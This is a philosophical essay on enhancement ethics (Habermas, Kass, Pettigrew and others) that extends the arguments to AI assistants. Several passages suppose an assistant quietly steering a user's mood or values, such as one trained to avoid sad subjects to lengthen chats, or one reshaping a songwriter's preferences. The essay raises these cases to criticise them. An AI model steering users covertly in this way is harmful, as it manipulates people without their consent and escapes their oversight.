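Sandel was a member of the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush and which Leon Kass chaired from 2001 to 2005. Its report *Beyond Therapy* (2003) examines the use of biotechnology to pursue better children, superior performance, ageless bodies and happy souls. The report gives more weight than Sandel does to the means people use. A runner who trains for a year can feel why she is faster, because her own activity caused it. If a drug makes her faster, she experiences the result but played no part in it that she could understand or take credit for.

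Steroids are the standard example, and Commentary's *Beyond Therapy*, a review of the report, adds everyday drugs. Ritalin can sharpen concentration in people whose attention is already normal. In people without a mental illness, Zoloft and Paxil produce contentment and self-esteem "without the hard work of self-improvement".

One reply is that nobody values effort in everything. People who buy a washing machine do not feel they have cheated. Natural talent also spares people effort, and nobody admires a gifted pianist less for needing fewer lessons. The best reply is that most enhancements leave the work to be done. An athlete on steroids still has to train, and a student who has taken a stimulant still has to read the book. So the argument is strong only when the activity is worth doing for its own sake and the technology does it for the person, which drugs seldom do.

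### Moods without a cause

In discussing mood, Kass says that no music lover would be satisfied with a pill that gave the pleasure of listening to Mozart without the music. Most feelings are about something, as pride is about something a person has done and grief is about someone who has died. A drug that produces pride in a man who has done nothing gives him a false idea of how his life is going, and he may act on it.

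This argument does not depend on effort, since the music lover only has to sit and listen. It also covers more cases than the experience machine does, because a single feeling can be out of place in an otherwise ordinary life.

Defenders of enhancement can answer that a drug brings feelings closer to the facts when it cheers someone who is gloomier than their circumstances warrant. Some people are also born cheerful, and nobody thinks they are deluded. A cheerful temperament is not about anything in particular, so it cannot easily be mistaken. Kass's argument therefore applies to particular feelings that have no basis, such as pride without an achievement. It applies much less to raising a person's general cheerfulness, provided that bad news can still make them sad.

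### Human nature and equal rights

Francis Fukuyama makes a political objection in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), arguing that equal rights rest on a nature that all human beings share. People differ in looks, strength and intelligence, but he thinks they all have something he calls Factor X, which entitles them to a minimum of respect. Factor X is the whole human combination of reason, emotion, language and other traits, rather than any single one, because people have different amounts of each. If some people changed that combination in themselves or their children, they might claim more rights than the rest, who could no longer use a shared nature as their best argument for equality. This fear has some historical support, since people who wanted to deny others rights have often begun by describing them as a different kind of being.

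Buchanan argues in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that a person's moral standing depends on meeting a threshold. Anyone who can think about what to do and answer for it to others has full standing, and more ability does not increase it. Countries already apply this idea when they give a Nobel laureate one vote, the same as any other citizen. Enhanced people would be further above the threshold, but everyone else would still have full standing.

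A threshold based on reasoning doesn't by itself explain why newborn babies and people with severe dementia have rights. Buchanan's argument also shows only that enhanced people would be wrong to claim a higher status, and they might claim it anyway. Fukuyama's argument is best read as a warning about power, and how worrying it is depends on who gets the technology. A cheap memory drug that everyone can buy poses little threat to equality, but a package of genetic changes that only rich families can afford might pose a serious one.

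### Values that depend on being human

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar defends what he calls species-relativism, the view that what is worth wanting depends on the kind of being that wants it. Dogs have a far better sense of smell than people, yet nobody concludes that people should care about lampposts as dogs do. Agar thinks the superior minds of posthumans would likewise give people no reason to adopt posthuman values. If he is right, a posthuman life could be excellent for a posthuman without giving any human a reason to become posthuman.

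Bostrom replies in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism. He agrees that something does not become valuable just because posthumans would value it, since they could be mistaken, as people can. But he thinks value can be rooted in human dispositions and still include things that people could appreciate only after changing. Similarly, someone who has never heard music may be disposed to love it.

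Bostrom counts the reactions of the people we could become, while Agar counts those of people as they are. Bostrom's view needs a limit, because Parfit's addict also values the drug once he has started taking it. Agar's needs one too, because education changes what people value and few parents regret it. In a later book, *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar objects only to radical enhancement and accepts moderate improvements within or near the human range. So his argument hardly applies to the woman who wants to remember names as well as her sister does.

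### Keeping what is already good

G. A. Cohen was a socialist, but he thought that existing valuable things have a claim to be kept even when something better could replace them. Suppose a woman loves her dog, Fido. Someone offers her another dog, Rex, whom she believes she would come to love even more, but she has to give up Fido to get him. Many people would keep Fido. One reason is that he is valuable in himself, and another is the history she shares with him. A person who always traded for the better dog would be treating Fido as if only the amount of value he holds mattered.

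This lets critics of enhancement pass the reversal test without claiming that the present level of anything is best. A man whose friends love his slow, dry way of talking has a reason to keep it even if a quicker wit would make him more popular. This kind of reason does not apply to bad things, such as migraines, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

Cohen thought that his view told against enhancement. The philosopher John Danaher, in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, argues that it can do the reverse. Jonathan Pugh, Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu had already noticed that a longer life preserves something valuable, and that a mood drug might help to preserve a marriage. Danaher turns this observation into a general argument:

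1. People ought to keep their current set of values in preference to a different set, even a potentially better one.
2. Giving priority to biomedical enhancement can help them to keep it, because other technologies threaten it.
3. So people ought to give priority to biomedical enhancement.

Danaher sees automation as a threat in three areas of life. Work gives people mastery and standing as well as income. Democratic government depends on citizens being able to follow and take part in decisions, which gets harder when officials defer to algorithms. An achievement belongs to a person only if what they did and thought is suitably linked to the result. Danaher imagines a surgeon who has spent her life mastering her craft when the hospital buys robots that are more precise and never tire. Patients may do better, but she loses much of what gave her life meaning. If the hospital had instead invested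 in drugs that steadied her hands and improved her concentration, patients might have done as well and she would still be operating.

Critics can ask why a conservative should not resist both the robots and the drugs. Danaher concedes that this would be ideal but doubts it is feasible, because commercial and political pressures for automation are so strong. He also argues that drugs have an advantage because they strengthen general abilities that people use in all three areas, whereas the machines that threaten those areas would remain separate until someone built a general machine intelligence. This contrast is now outdated, because general-purpose AI models do office work, advise officials and help people run their private lives.

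A further objection is that automation is advancing much faster than biomedicine, and Danaher calls the effects of existing enhancers "rather modest". He answers that a greater threat is a stronger reason to give the remedy priority, but this is true only if more money would produce a remedy that works. Danaher shows that conservatives cannot oppose enhancement just because it changes people, since forgoing it may lose more of what they value. He gives less reason to think that drugs are the best way to preserve what they value. It may be easier to change how machines help, so that people keep doing the things they care about.

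### From pills to chatbots

Bioconservatives used to fear that technology would give people too much power over themselves. Since 2025, writers have applied several bioconservative arguments to AI, but they fear that people will give up powers they already have. The University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) contrasts transhumanists, who dreamed of uploading their minds into machines, with people today, who are outsourcing their memory, reasoning and even empathy to AI and losing faculties they once thought they had a duty to cultivate.

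The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, announced a Council on AI Ethics in February 2026, modelled on Kass's council. Its founding document, The New Atlantis' *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), opposes transhumanism but is mostly about chatbots. The council asks whether only the result of thinking matters or also the way a person gets there. It imagines a student who goes to thank a teacher for a wise lecture and learns that ChatGPT wrote it. The student may feel cheated, but the council thinks the deeper loss may be the teacher's, because he skipped the reflection on his experience and his audience that would have made him a better teacher.

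The old argument about effort is much stronger against AI than it was against drugs. A student who takes a stimulant still has to write the essay, whereas a chatbot can write it for them. Danaher, who favours enhancement, agrees with the conservatives on this point because he thinks relying on machines can break the link between a person and an achievement.

The council admits that people have always offloaded mental work. Socrates worried that writing would weaken memory, and even a map and compass would once have looked like a shortcut. The council also describes a case that counts against its own unease. Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student at the University of Notre Dame, uses delivery robots so that she does not have to ask for a favour every time she wants a snack. She also uses ChatGPT to make practice problems that her screen reader can handle, and with them she passed maths and science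 courses that had been inaccessible to her. The council wonders whether her story is also a sign that kindness is failing in society, but it accepts that rejecting her gains would seem churlish. Her case fits the two conditions for the argument about effort, because she did not value asking strangers for help with lunch for its own sake, and the AI gave her more to do in mathematics.

Kass's argument about mood returns in the council's discussion of "plastic flowers", a phrase it takes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. MacIntyre was describing bureaucracies that imitate personal touches, as when a large hospital puts the same cheap artificial bouquet in every room. The council sees chatbots' warmth the same way, because it makes people feel that someone cares about them when nobody does. Yet the council also cites a comparison in which evaluators judged 45% of a chatbot's answers to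 medical questions empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6% of doctors' answers. In The Hastings Center's *Don't Settle for Plastic Flowers*, Nancy Berlinger welcomes the council's document but says she appreciates a machine designed to show empathy, because people and institutions do not always show it. Simulated empathy may be better than none, but it does harm if it leads people to stop caring for one another.

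Religious writers have taken up the idea of the gift. *Fragility and Flourishing* (Burke, Contino and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Von Hügel Institute in Cambridge, combines a theological case for human dignity with worries about economics and medicine. It suggests that pausing to acknowledge human limits, including mortality, makes room for reflection. But it also quotes *Antiqua et Nova*, a 2025 Vatican document which teaches that human creativity comes from God and glorifies him when used rightly. On that view, the ability to invent is itself a gift, so gratitude for what one has been given cannot rule out technology in general.

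The paper is less convincing when it warns that people who replace their bank cards with microchips implanted in their hands, for convenience, risk moving towards a posthuman condition. These chips do the same job as the cards. Its section on medicine is more useful. Patients often assume that an AI system's output is objective and free of error, so the paper recommends that doctors treat the output as one source among many, which they and their patients can question.

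In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, James Hughes (2026) argues that Agar's case applies to superintelligent machines. Hughes is a transhumanist and one of the four whom Agar attacked in *Humanity's End*. He still thinks Agar was wrong about enhanced people, who would arrive one at a time and remain part of families and democracies. A woman who gets a neural prosthesis for dementia, for example, is still someone's daughter, and she still votes and grieves. But he now thinks Agar was right to worry about beings with abilities beyond human understanding, if those beings are machines. Even if the machines meant well, people would be living under their rule, and Hughes argues that nothing obliges humanity to create beings that would replace or govern it.

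Hughes rests much of this on the claim that enhancement is gradual, while superintelligent machines are arriving all at once. The council gives a reason to doubt that gradual change is safe, using the example of the writer Meghan O'Rourke, whose chronic illness left her short of energy. At first ChatGPT felt like an intern and restored her sense of agency. As she relied on it more and taught it her style, it came to seem like a ghost that had colonized her brain, though each step had been reasonable when she took it. Gradual change is reassuring only if people can still notice what they are losing and go back, and neither a chatbot nor a neural prosthesis guarantees that.

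### What bears on an assistant's conduct

Agar's and Fukuyama's arguments require little of an assistant. Agar's is about what a person has reason to become, and an adult can weigh it for themselves. Fukuyama's is about laws and access to technology, which an assistant cannot settle by discouraging one person from taking a memory drug. Both arguments are worth explaining to someone who asks about radical enhancement, but they don't justify refusing to discuss it.

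Whether to regard a trait as a gift is also mostly up to the person who has it. If a healthy man asks how to improve his memory, his possible lack of humility is not the assistant's business. A parent asking how to improve a child is a different case, because the child has not chosen anything and has to live with the parent's attitude. An assistant can itself show the drive to mastery that Sandel dislikes, and encourage it in users, if it treats every trait they mention as a problem to fix. Kamm's worry about imagination is especially relevant to assistants, because a popular one that suggests the same few familiar improvements could make many people's lives more alike.

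Littlejohn (2026), in *Claude Is Not Your Friend*, gives an example of unrequested improvement. He asked Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for help managing his time. It offered practical tips and then told him that he was "trying to solve an anxiety problem with productivity hacks", which left him dumbstruck. Kass might have approved of the remark, since it directed Littlejohn away from a technique and towards the cause of his trouble. Littlejohn still regards even the best uses of such tools as a dangerous temptation in a world where people are isolated. Someone might welcome an accurate remark about their character from a friend but find it strange coming from a product.

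The arguments about effort and mood apply directly to an AI assistant, because it can replace a person's effort and affect their mood. It can write the grieving man's letter to his sister, or it can help him work out what he wants to say. If the letter is to the gas company, he gains nothing by writing it himself. When the assistant praises weak work, it produces pride without achievement, which is what Kass objected to in a pill. Hughes's version of Agar adds that advice should come with reasons the person can follow and dispute, because people who can't assess the advice they get are still taking orders, even when the advice is good.

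It is up to the person to apply Cohen's argument, because only they know which parts of their life they would not exchange. But an assistant can easily overlook it. Suppose the grieving man has kept a voicemail from his brother, and it makes him sad whenever he plays it. An assistant planning more cheerful evenings for him might well begin by telling him to delete it. He has a good reason to keep it, but the assistant would have to ask him to find out.

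## Habermas on being the author of one's own life

If an assistant asks the grieving man about his voicemail before suggesting that he delete it, the decision stays with him. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas based an objection to enhancement on who makes such decisions. In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas (2003) argues that parents who choose their children's genes may make it harder for those children to see themselves as authors of their own lives. Authorship, in his sense, means that people can regard their life history as their own and answer for it. He borrows Søren Kierkegaard's picture of a person as an editor who decides what to make of material that someone else chose.

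Habermas worries that genetic design could damage the freedom and equality people need to decide for themselves how to live. He thinks philosophers in a free society should not tell people how to live, because citizens reasonably disagree about that. Unlike many critics of enhancement, he does not think that genes are sacred or that nature sets limits people must respect.

### The argument

Put in order, the argument has five premises:

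1. People treat what has grown differently from what someone has made, and genetic design turns part of a person into something made.
2. To see themselves as the authors of their lives, people need to trace their beginning to something that no other person decided, such as nature or God.
3. Children can answer back to the way their parents raise them, but not to a genetic choice.
4. Genetic design therefore makes the designer and the designed unequal in a way that neither can later undo.
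5. Designers avoid this wrong only if they can presume the future person's consent, and they can presume it only when they are preventing something that practically everyone would reject.

If the premises are true, parents may use genetic technology to prevent severe disease but not to give a child traits they happen to prefer.

The grown and the made differ partly in the attitude people take toward them. A carpenter can do as she likes with a plank, but a farmer or a doctor has to work with something that grows by itself. Habermas fears that genetic designers will treat embryos as carpenters treat wood. A teenager who had simply lived in her body may then, on learning that it was designed, start to see it as the designers did, as a product with a specification.

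The premise about beginnings draws on Hannah Arendt, who thought that people feel able to start something new because every birth is a new start. Family and culture shape everyone, but Habermas thinks people can still tell themselves apart from those influences because something about them came earlier and nobody in the family chose it. If their parents chose that too, it becomes harder for them to tell the two apart.

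Habermas admits that upbringing can be oppressive. But parents who push a daughter towards the piano do so by talking to her, and they have reasons, even if she is too young to weigh them. Later she can dispute those reasons or work through the damage in therapy. If her parents picked her genes for musical talent, she can still complain to them, but that cannot change what they did. This is no problem if she loves music, but she might have wanted to be an athlete, and he says nobody can rule out such cases in advance.

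Children normally grow out of depending on their parents. The fact that their parents brought them into existence is permanent, but Habermas thinks it is harmless because it does not determine what the children are like. A designer determines some of the child's traits, and the child can never do the same to the designer. Habermas doubts that a democratic vote would repair this inequality. A parliament that required certain enhancements would impose an idea of the good life on its citizens, and one that only allowed them would leave parents responsible for each choice.

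Habermas sets treatment apart because of consent. A doctor who corrects a gene for a terrible disease can expect the patient to approve one day, and can treat the embryo as someone who will have a say. Habermas also accepts strengthening the immune system and prolonging life as goals that fit with medicine, so the line he draws differs slightly from the usual one between treatment and enhancement.

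Habermas makes this argument tentatively. He wonders why people wouldn't get used to having designed genes, as they got used to the ideas of Copernicus and Darwin. He claims only that designers may damage how a child sees herself, not that they violate her rights. He describes the result as a reason for caution, not a conclusive moral argument.

### Genes do not fix a life

Supporters of enhancement have often been rude about the book. Allen Buchanan called the argument "profound-sounding rhetoric about freedom", and John Harris thought it came from a "bamboozled mind". Pugh (2015), in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, looks for better liberal objections and argues that the usual ones fall short because Habermas had already replied to them. Critics say that parents shape children anyway, but Habermas has explained why talking to a child differs from choosing her genes. He has also explained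 why consent sets medical treatment apart, which critics overlook when they object that treatment changes genes too. Others accuse him of believing that genes determine a person's life, which he denies. A good objection has to show what is wrong with these replies.

The objection about genes is the easiest to set aside. Habermas says that learning that her genes were designed could change how a person relates to herself, however much or little those genes affect her, because the change "would take place in the mind". Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, builds a defence of Habermas on this point. Critics such as Oliver Feeney and Nicolae Morar treat the argument as a forecast of what edited genes will do to people, and answer with findings about how genes and surroundings interact. Wienmeister thinks Habermas is instead asking whether people want to live in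 a society where parents have this choice at all. Once the choice exists, even a child with unedited genes can ask her parents why they did not edit them. Wienmeister also cites Robert Sparrow's point that enhancements go out of date, so a child with this year's best genes may feel inferior to children born later.

Wienmeister acknowledges that this defence makes it harder to say why genetic design is worse than education, because on this defence it does not matter what the genes do. Defenders could look for evidence that genetic design does special damage to people's understanding of themselves. Or they could treat design and education alike, as kinds of parental influence that a community can debate. A community might then conclude that some enhancements belong to a good life and that future people would agree, and Habermas could not show that it was wrong.

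There is little evidence of special damage so far. Dieter Birnbacher pointed out that test-tube babies have grown up and that others have no trouble treating them as equals. Habermas replied that he was worried about how designed people would see themselves, not about discrimination. Both points are fair, but ordinary fertility treatment does not involve choosing a child's talents, so the experience of test-tube babies does not settle whether choosing them would do harm.

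### Upbringing and wider choices

The comparison with upbringing is a stronger objection to Habermas's argument. Harris says that if other people's influence destroyed autonomy, nobody would ever have had any. Habermas considers parents who drill a gifted small child to become a tennis champion before she is old enough to accept or refuse. He agrees that this could be as irreversible as a genetic choice, and he criticizes it on the same grounds. That is consistent, but it means that what matters most is whether people can later revise what others have done to them, not whether it was done through their genes.

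Pugh adds that other people influence children before birth too. A mother's diet affects her baby's development, and some researchers report benefits from playing music to a foetus. Nobody thinks a woman is any less the author of her life because her mother played music to her before she was born.

Pugh also finds a tension between the premise about beginnings and the premise about consent. If people need a genome that nobody chose, then a child whose parents removed a disease gene lacks one just as much as a child whose parents improved her memory. Presumed consent may make the treatment permissible, but the parents still chose part of the child's genome. Ideas of health also depend on values, since some deaf parents do not regard deafness as something to cure. Habermas could reply that people need a beginning they can accept, even if someone else decided it. That seems to be the best version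 of his view, though it makes his argument depend almost entirely on consent.

Buchanan and three colleagues use the term "general-purpose means" for traits that help with almost any plan of life, such as a good memory. Parents might presume a child's consent to enhancing these traits, and Nick Bostrom argues that an enhanced child might have more choices, not fewer. Habermas answers that parents cannot know that such an enhancement will help their child. People who cannot forget may suffer for it, and a very intelligent child may grow up restlessly ambitious or attract envy. He even thinks that a mild physical handicap might be an advantage.

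Jon Turney's review of the book in Times Higher Education, *Will we be the authors of our lives?* (2003), finds this answer particularly weak, because the benefits of greater intelligence might well be worth the risk. Pugh makes a similar point about bedtime stories. Parents cannot be certain that stories will not make a child melancholy, but they reasonably expect the stories to help her learn to read.

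Pugh still takes the unhappy cases seriously. Future technology might let people reverse an enhancement, as Bostrom suggests, but a child who hated hers could have to wait years before anyone accepted her decision. Her parents might refuse to help, and she might be afraid to tell them if they had paid a lot for it. Even a small risk of such distress is a reason not to choose a trait that commits a child to one kind of life, though it is a much weaker reason not to improve her memory slightly, which few people would resent.

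### Adults who change themselves

In *Habermas, Human Agency, and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Herissone-Kelly (2012) defends a different part of the argument. He suggests that people fully own an action only if it comes from abilities that neither they nor anyone else wholly chose. Many actions matter to people partly because they do them themselves. A man who covers a mile in four minutes with motorized casings on his legs has missed the point of running it. Herissone-Kelly feels the same about a man who alters his genes to run that fast, even if he still has to train. He thinks people can take responsibility for the abilities they find in themselves and those they develop from these by learning, but that an ability someone adds from outside remains foreign.

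He concedes that this hardly fits designed children. A girl born with an enhanced ear for music discovers it as she would any other talent, and she can make it her own even though someone else is responsible for its origin. His argument applies better to adults who enhance themselves, but even there it seems too strong. A man with altered genes still has to run, unlike the man whose casings run for him. If a short-sighted woman has laser surgery and takes up archery, people credit her, not the surgery, when she hits the target.

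Habermas does not condemn adults who set out to change who they are. Early in the book, he asks whether it would make much difference if adults altered their own genes, and he sounds uneasy about it. He is clearer in the postscript, where he says his objection does not apply to people who choose a genetic change for themselves, which he compares to cosmetic surgery. Herissone-Kelly's description of him as silent about self-enhancement is therefore not quite right.

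### Choosing embryos for intelligence

Companies now sell something close to what Habermas feared, although it involves choosing among embryos, not altering them. When a couple's fertility treatment produces several embryos, a company can estimate a trait for each by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, Nucleus Genomics says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits such as height, eye colour and intelligence.

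In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported that the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest predictions, the top embryo would be only about 7 points above what parents would get, on average, by choosing at random, because such predictions usually spread about evenly around their average. Even those 7 points depend on the model being right and on the top embryo leading to a birth. A model may also mistake the advantages of growing up in a well-off family for the effects of genes, and embryos from the same couple would share those advantages equally.

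Radar Digital notes that the projection does not prove any real benefit, and that organizations question its accuracy and clinical use. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, reports that fertility doctors and geneticists are telling parents to slow down. Porneso (2026), a doctoral researcher in genetics at the University of Oslo, contrasts these products with established prenatal tests in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*. Doctors can reliably detect an extra chromosome as early as the tenth week of pregnancy, and they can look for a specific mutation in one gene for a disease such as sickle cell anaemia. Porneso reports that professional organizations have called the promise of smarter and healthier children premature and reckless, though scientists disagree among themselves.

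Dolan (2026), in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, describes a study in which 61% of participants were willing to screen embryos for traits that are not medical. When asked in general terms, people were more in favor of screening for disease. But when 1,467 Americans had to pick between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. This complicates Habermas's position, because the line he draws depends on wide agreement about which evils are extreme. However, the participants were choosing as parents might, and he needs the child's consent.

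His argument also applies less clearly to selecting an embryo than to designing one, because selection doesn't change the embryo's genes. If the parents had picked another embryo, they would have had a different child, so this one cannot complain that they should have given her different genes. Habermas discusses this difficulty using the choice of a child's sex, and he answers that other people may still criticize a decision when the child cannot. He also objects to creating embryos on the condition that they pass a genetic test, though he says he is unsure about the most severe diseases.

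Habermas's worry about expectations applies however well the science works. Suppose a couple pay for the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, and their daughter turns out to be average at school. The test has done nothing for her, but she may still have to live with her parents' disappointment. She can argue with them about it, as children of ambitious parents always have, so her situation is closer to having pushy parents than to having designed genes.

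### From genes to conversations

*The Future of Human Nature* is about choices that people make for a child before birth. Applying it to an AI that influences an adult's thinking and mood extends the argument, and each premise needs checking separately. If a man asks an assistant to help him become more patient, he is changing himself, and Habermas does not object to that. The extension matters only for influence that people have not asked for.

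Some of the difference between the grown and the made also applies to AI assistants. Habermas distinguishes trying to reach an understanding with someone from working out how they will react in order to get a result. If an assistant tells the grieving man that ringing his sister might help, and explains why, it gives him something he can consider. But if the developer finds that people chat for longer when the assistant avoids sad subjects, and trains it to change the subject, the man's mood becomes partly something the developer has made. Still, he is fifty and had a character long before he had an assistant, so the developer is at most altering something that has already grown.

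For the same reason, the premise about beginnings does not apply to him. No developer chose the traits he was born with, and he can compare how he thinks now with how he thought before he used the assistant. A girl who has talked to an assistant since she was four may find that comparison harder. But nobody designed her genes, and the assistant is part of her upbringing.

The biggest difference between an assistant's influence and a genetic choice is that adults can object and leave. The grieving man can tell the assistant to stop cheering him up, or he can stop using it, but he will do so only if he notices what it is doing. After a challenge from Ronald Dworkin, Habermas considered whether secrecy would remove the harm of genetic design, since a child who never learns about the design cannot feel at odds with it. He replied that hiding such an important fact adds deception to the original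 wrong. The same goes for an assistant that quietly steers its users, and their silence is no evidence that they agree. Its influence may also change what they want, so that they no longer wish to object.

Even if the man notices, he complains to the assistant rather than to the people who decided how it should behave. A daughter can ask her father why he made her practise the piano, and he knows his reasons. If the man asks the assistant why it is so encouraging, the explanation it gives may not be the developer's real reason. His complaint may change the rest of the conversation but not the assistant's training.

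So the man and the developer are also unequal, but not in the same way as a designed child and its designer. The man cannot reshape the developer as the developer can reshape his assistant, but he can stop depending on it. More seriously, the developer does not answer to him as a parent might. Parents usually love their children and have to live with the results of how they raised them, whereas a developer may never hear how his life turned out. Newspapers and advertisers also influence people without answering to each of them, but a newspaper cannot adapt its next sentence to what a reader has just confessed.

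Of Habermas's ideas, consent applies best to an AI assistant, and it applies more strictly. Parents and doctors have to presume an embryo's consent because they cannot ask for it. An assistant is usually talking to the person whose consent matters, so it has much less excuse for presuming. It can reasonably presume consent to small choices, such as wording, that nobody wants to approve one by one, and to helping someone in immediate danger, but in most other cases it can ask.

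This makes the line between treatment and enhancement much less important for adults. If a healthy woman asks for help becoming more confident, she has consented to an enhancement. If a depressed man asks for a soup recipe and the assistant tries to improve his mood without telling him, he has not consented, even though lifting his mood might count as treatment.

An assistant can still make suggestions. Habermas accepts that people can sometimes know what would be good for someone else, but he thinks they can be wrong and should offer such knowledge only as advice to someone they already know as an individual. If the grieving man has told an assistant a good deal about his family, it can suggest that he seems to miss his sister. It should do so openly, so that he can correct any misunderstanding.

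## When help changes what a person wants

The grieving man can judge a suggestion about his sister because he knows what he wants from his family. But some help changes a person's wants, so an assistant cannot work out what to do just by asking what they want.

Suppose a songwriter tells an assistant that her songs are weak. The assistant can spend a year teaching her to write better ones, or it can write songs for her to perform. She would rather learn. But lessons would make her care more about the craft, while a year of finished songs would make her love performing and find drafting tedious. Her scores out of ten might look like this:

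| Who gives the score | Learning to write songs | Having songs written for her |
|---|---|---|
| The songwriter today | 8 | 5 |
| The songwriter after a year of lessons | 9 | 4 |
| The songwriter after a year of finished songs | 4 | 9 |

Whichever path she takes, at the end of the year she rates it a 9 and is glad she took it. A company selling either service could truthfully advertise that its customers are delighted, so her later approval doesn't show which path is better.

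*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes the general problem. People are supposed to choose based on their beliefs and values, but it is unclear how this applies to someone whose values will change. In one example, Aneri is choosing between the police and a job in conservation. She values conformity only slightly more than self-direction, so conservation suits her better now because it leaves some room for self-direction and police work leaves very little. But people tend to adopt the values of their workplace, and if she joined the police, the job would come to suit her slightly better than conservation suits her today.

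### Sour grapes and wants about wants

One reason to distrust a later self's approval is that people often learn to want what they can get. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* is named after the fable in which Aesop's fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The monk who has never pictured life outside the monastery may have an adaptive preference, and so may many people who grow up with few options. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes what people want from work, care and obedience.

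After a year of getting finished songs from the assistant, the songwriter may look down on writing partly because she can no longer do it. But adapting can also be healthy. A dancer who ruins her knee and comes to love teaching has not been fooled, and it would be cruel to tell her that her new love does not count. One test is whether the preference would survive if the lost option came back. If the songwriter turned down lessons even when they were free and easy, her new preference would look less like sour grapes, though it would still have come from the assistant.

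Harry Frankfurt offered another way to sort wants in 1971, based on whether a person wants to be moved by them. One addict wishes his craving for a drug did not move him, while another is content that it does. Frankfurt thought the first addict's craving was in an important sense not his own will. Pettigrew's character Giang shows how this distinction can justify changing someone's values. Giang values seriousness in everything, but he would like to value it a little less, as his friend Gail does, and he knows that spending time with her would have that effect. A friend who encouraged him to see more of Gail would be changing his values in a direction he already wants.

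If the songwriter wants to keep caring about craft, that counts against the finished songs in a way that her scores of 8 and 5 do not measure. But what she wants to want can change too. After a year, she may be relieved that she no longer cares about craft, just as the contented addict is happy with his craving. Frankfurt's distinction is therefore most useful before the AI starts helping.

### Experiences nobody can preview

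L. A. Paul explains why it is so hard to ask people in advance whether they want such a change. She calls an experience transformative if people can learn what it is like only by having it, and if it also changes their central preferences or goals. Her main example is becoming a parent.

Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know about what a transformative experience will be like before they have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Elizabeth Harman's reply that looking after a much younger sibling gives a person some idea of parenthood. Paul answers that parenthood may then not be transformative for that person. Amy Kind thinks the gap between familiar and new experiences is a matter of degree, so someone with a good imagination could build on the experience of babysitting to imagine being a parent.

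Sarah Moss explains why other people's reports may not be enough. Suppose half of the women who have given birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who declined an epidural do. A pregnant woman who has not decided about the epidural does not know that her own chance of finding it miraculous is one in two. An assistant could usefully tell the songwriter how thousands of other pupils felt about their lessons, but she might not know which of them she resembles.

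Even if better forecasts made every number in the table certain, she would still have to decide how much the later scores should count.

### Whose approval should count

The simplest rule is to follow the present self, who chooses lessons by 8 to 5. This protects her from a service that would change her and then cite her gratitude as justification. But it also rules out anything she might grow into that doesn't suit her current tastes, and few adults would want their lives run by what they valued at fifteen. The rule also becomes unclear when instructions are meant to last. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food and then asks it to order a burger. Each request came from her present self at the time, so the rule doesn't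 settle which one the assistant should follow.

Following the later self is roughly what Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. On their test, a nudge is acceptable if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept that the test gives no single answer when people would be happy with either outcome, as the songwriter would.

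The test can also give a bad answer. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes Deborah, who has a virus and wants a baby. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. If she goes ahead now, she will love that particular child and be glad she did not wait, but her future gladness is a terrible reason not to wait.

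Requiring a person's approval both before and after a change seems to fix this, but Pettigrew has a case against that rule too. The rule allows only the lessons, because Deborah's present self objects to conceiving now and the songwriter's present self objects to finished songs. In Pettigrew's case, a man gives parenthood 128 points and a child-free life 120. If he adopts, his values will change so that he gives parenthood 12 and a child-free life 8. He prefers parenthood both before and after, yet adopting moves him from a life he would have scored at 120 to one he scores at 12.

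Pettigrew proposes scoring each possible life by averaging the scores of the selves who would live it, weighted by how much the person choosing thinks each self should count. If the man gives his present self three times the weight of his later self, adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 and staying child-free scores 120, so he should stay child-free. With the same weights, the songwriter's lessons score ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 9 = 8.25 and the finished songs score ¾ × 5 + ¼ × 9 = 6. Because her two later selves would be equally pleased, lessons score higher whenever her present self has any weight.

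This seems the best of these rules, but it can still favour a change simply because the later self would be enthusiastic enough about it. Pettigrew also describes a man who now gives a child-free life 12 and parenthood 8, but who would give parenthood 128 once he had a child. Under this rule, parenthood scores 38, and Pettigrew accepts that a government could legitimately nudge him towards it. The result would reverse only if the man gave his present self more than 29 times the weight of his later self. A product that made people adore it could pass too. If finished songs made the songwriter so devoted to them that she rated them 20 on her scale, they would score 8.75, more than the lessons.

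Pettigrew lets people give less weight to a later self whose values seem alien to them, and none to one whose values they find morally abhorrent. That would rule out some of these cases, but it relies on weights that many people have never set and that an outsider can hardly discover. It also assumes that a score of 9 from one self means the same as a 9 from another.

### Reflection and its circularity

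Another approach is to ask what the person would endorse if they had all the facts and made no mistakes in reasoning. This is called endorsement on reflection, and some AI companies use a version of it in the rules for their models. Thaler and Sunstein's test already includes it, because they care about what people would say with full information and no bias.

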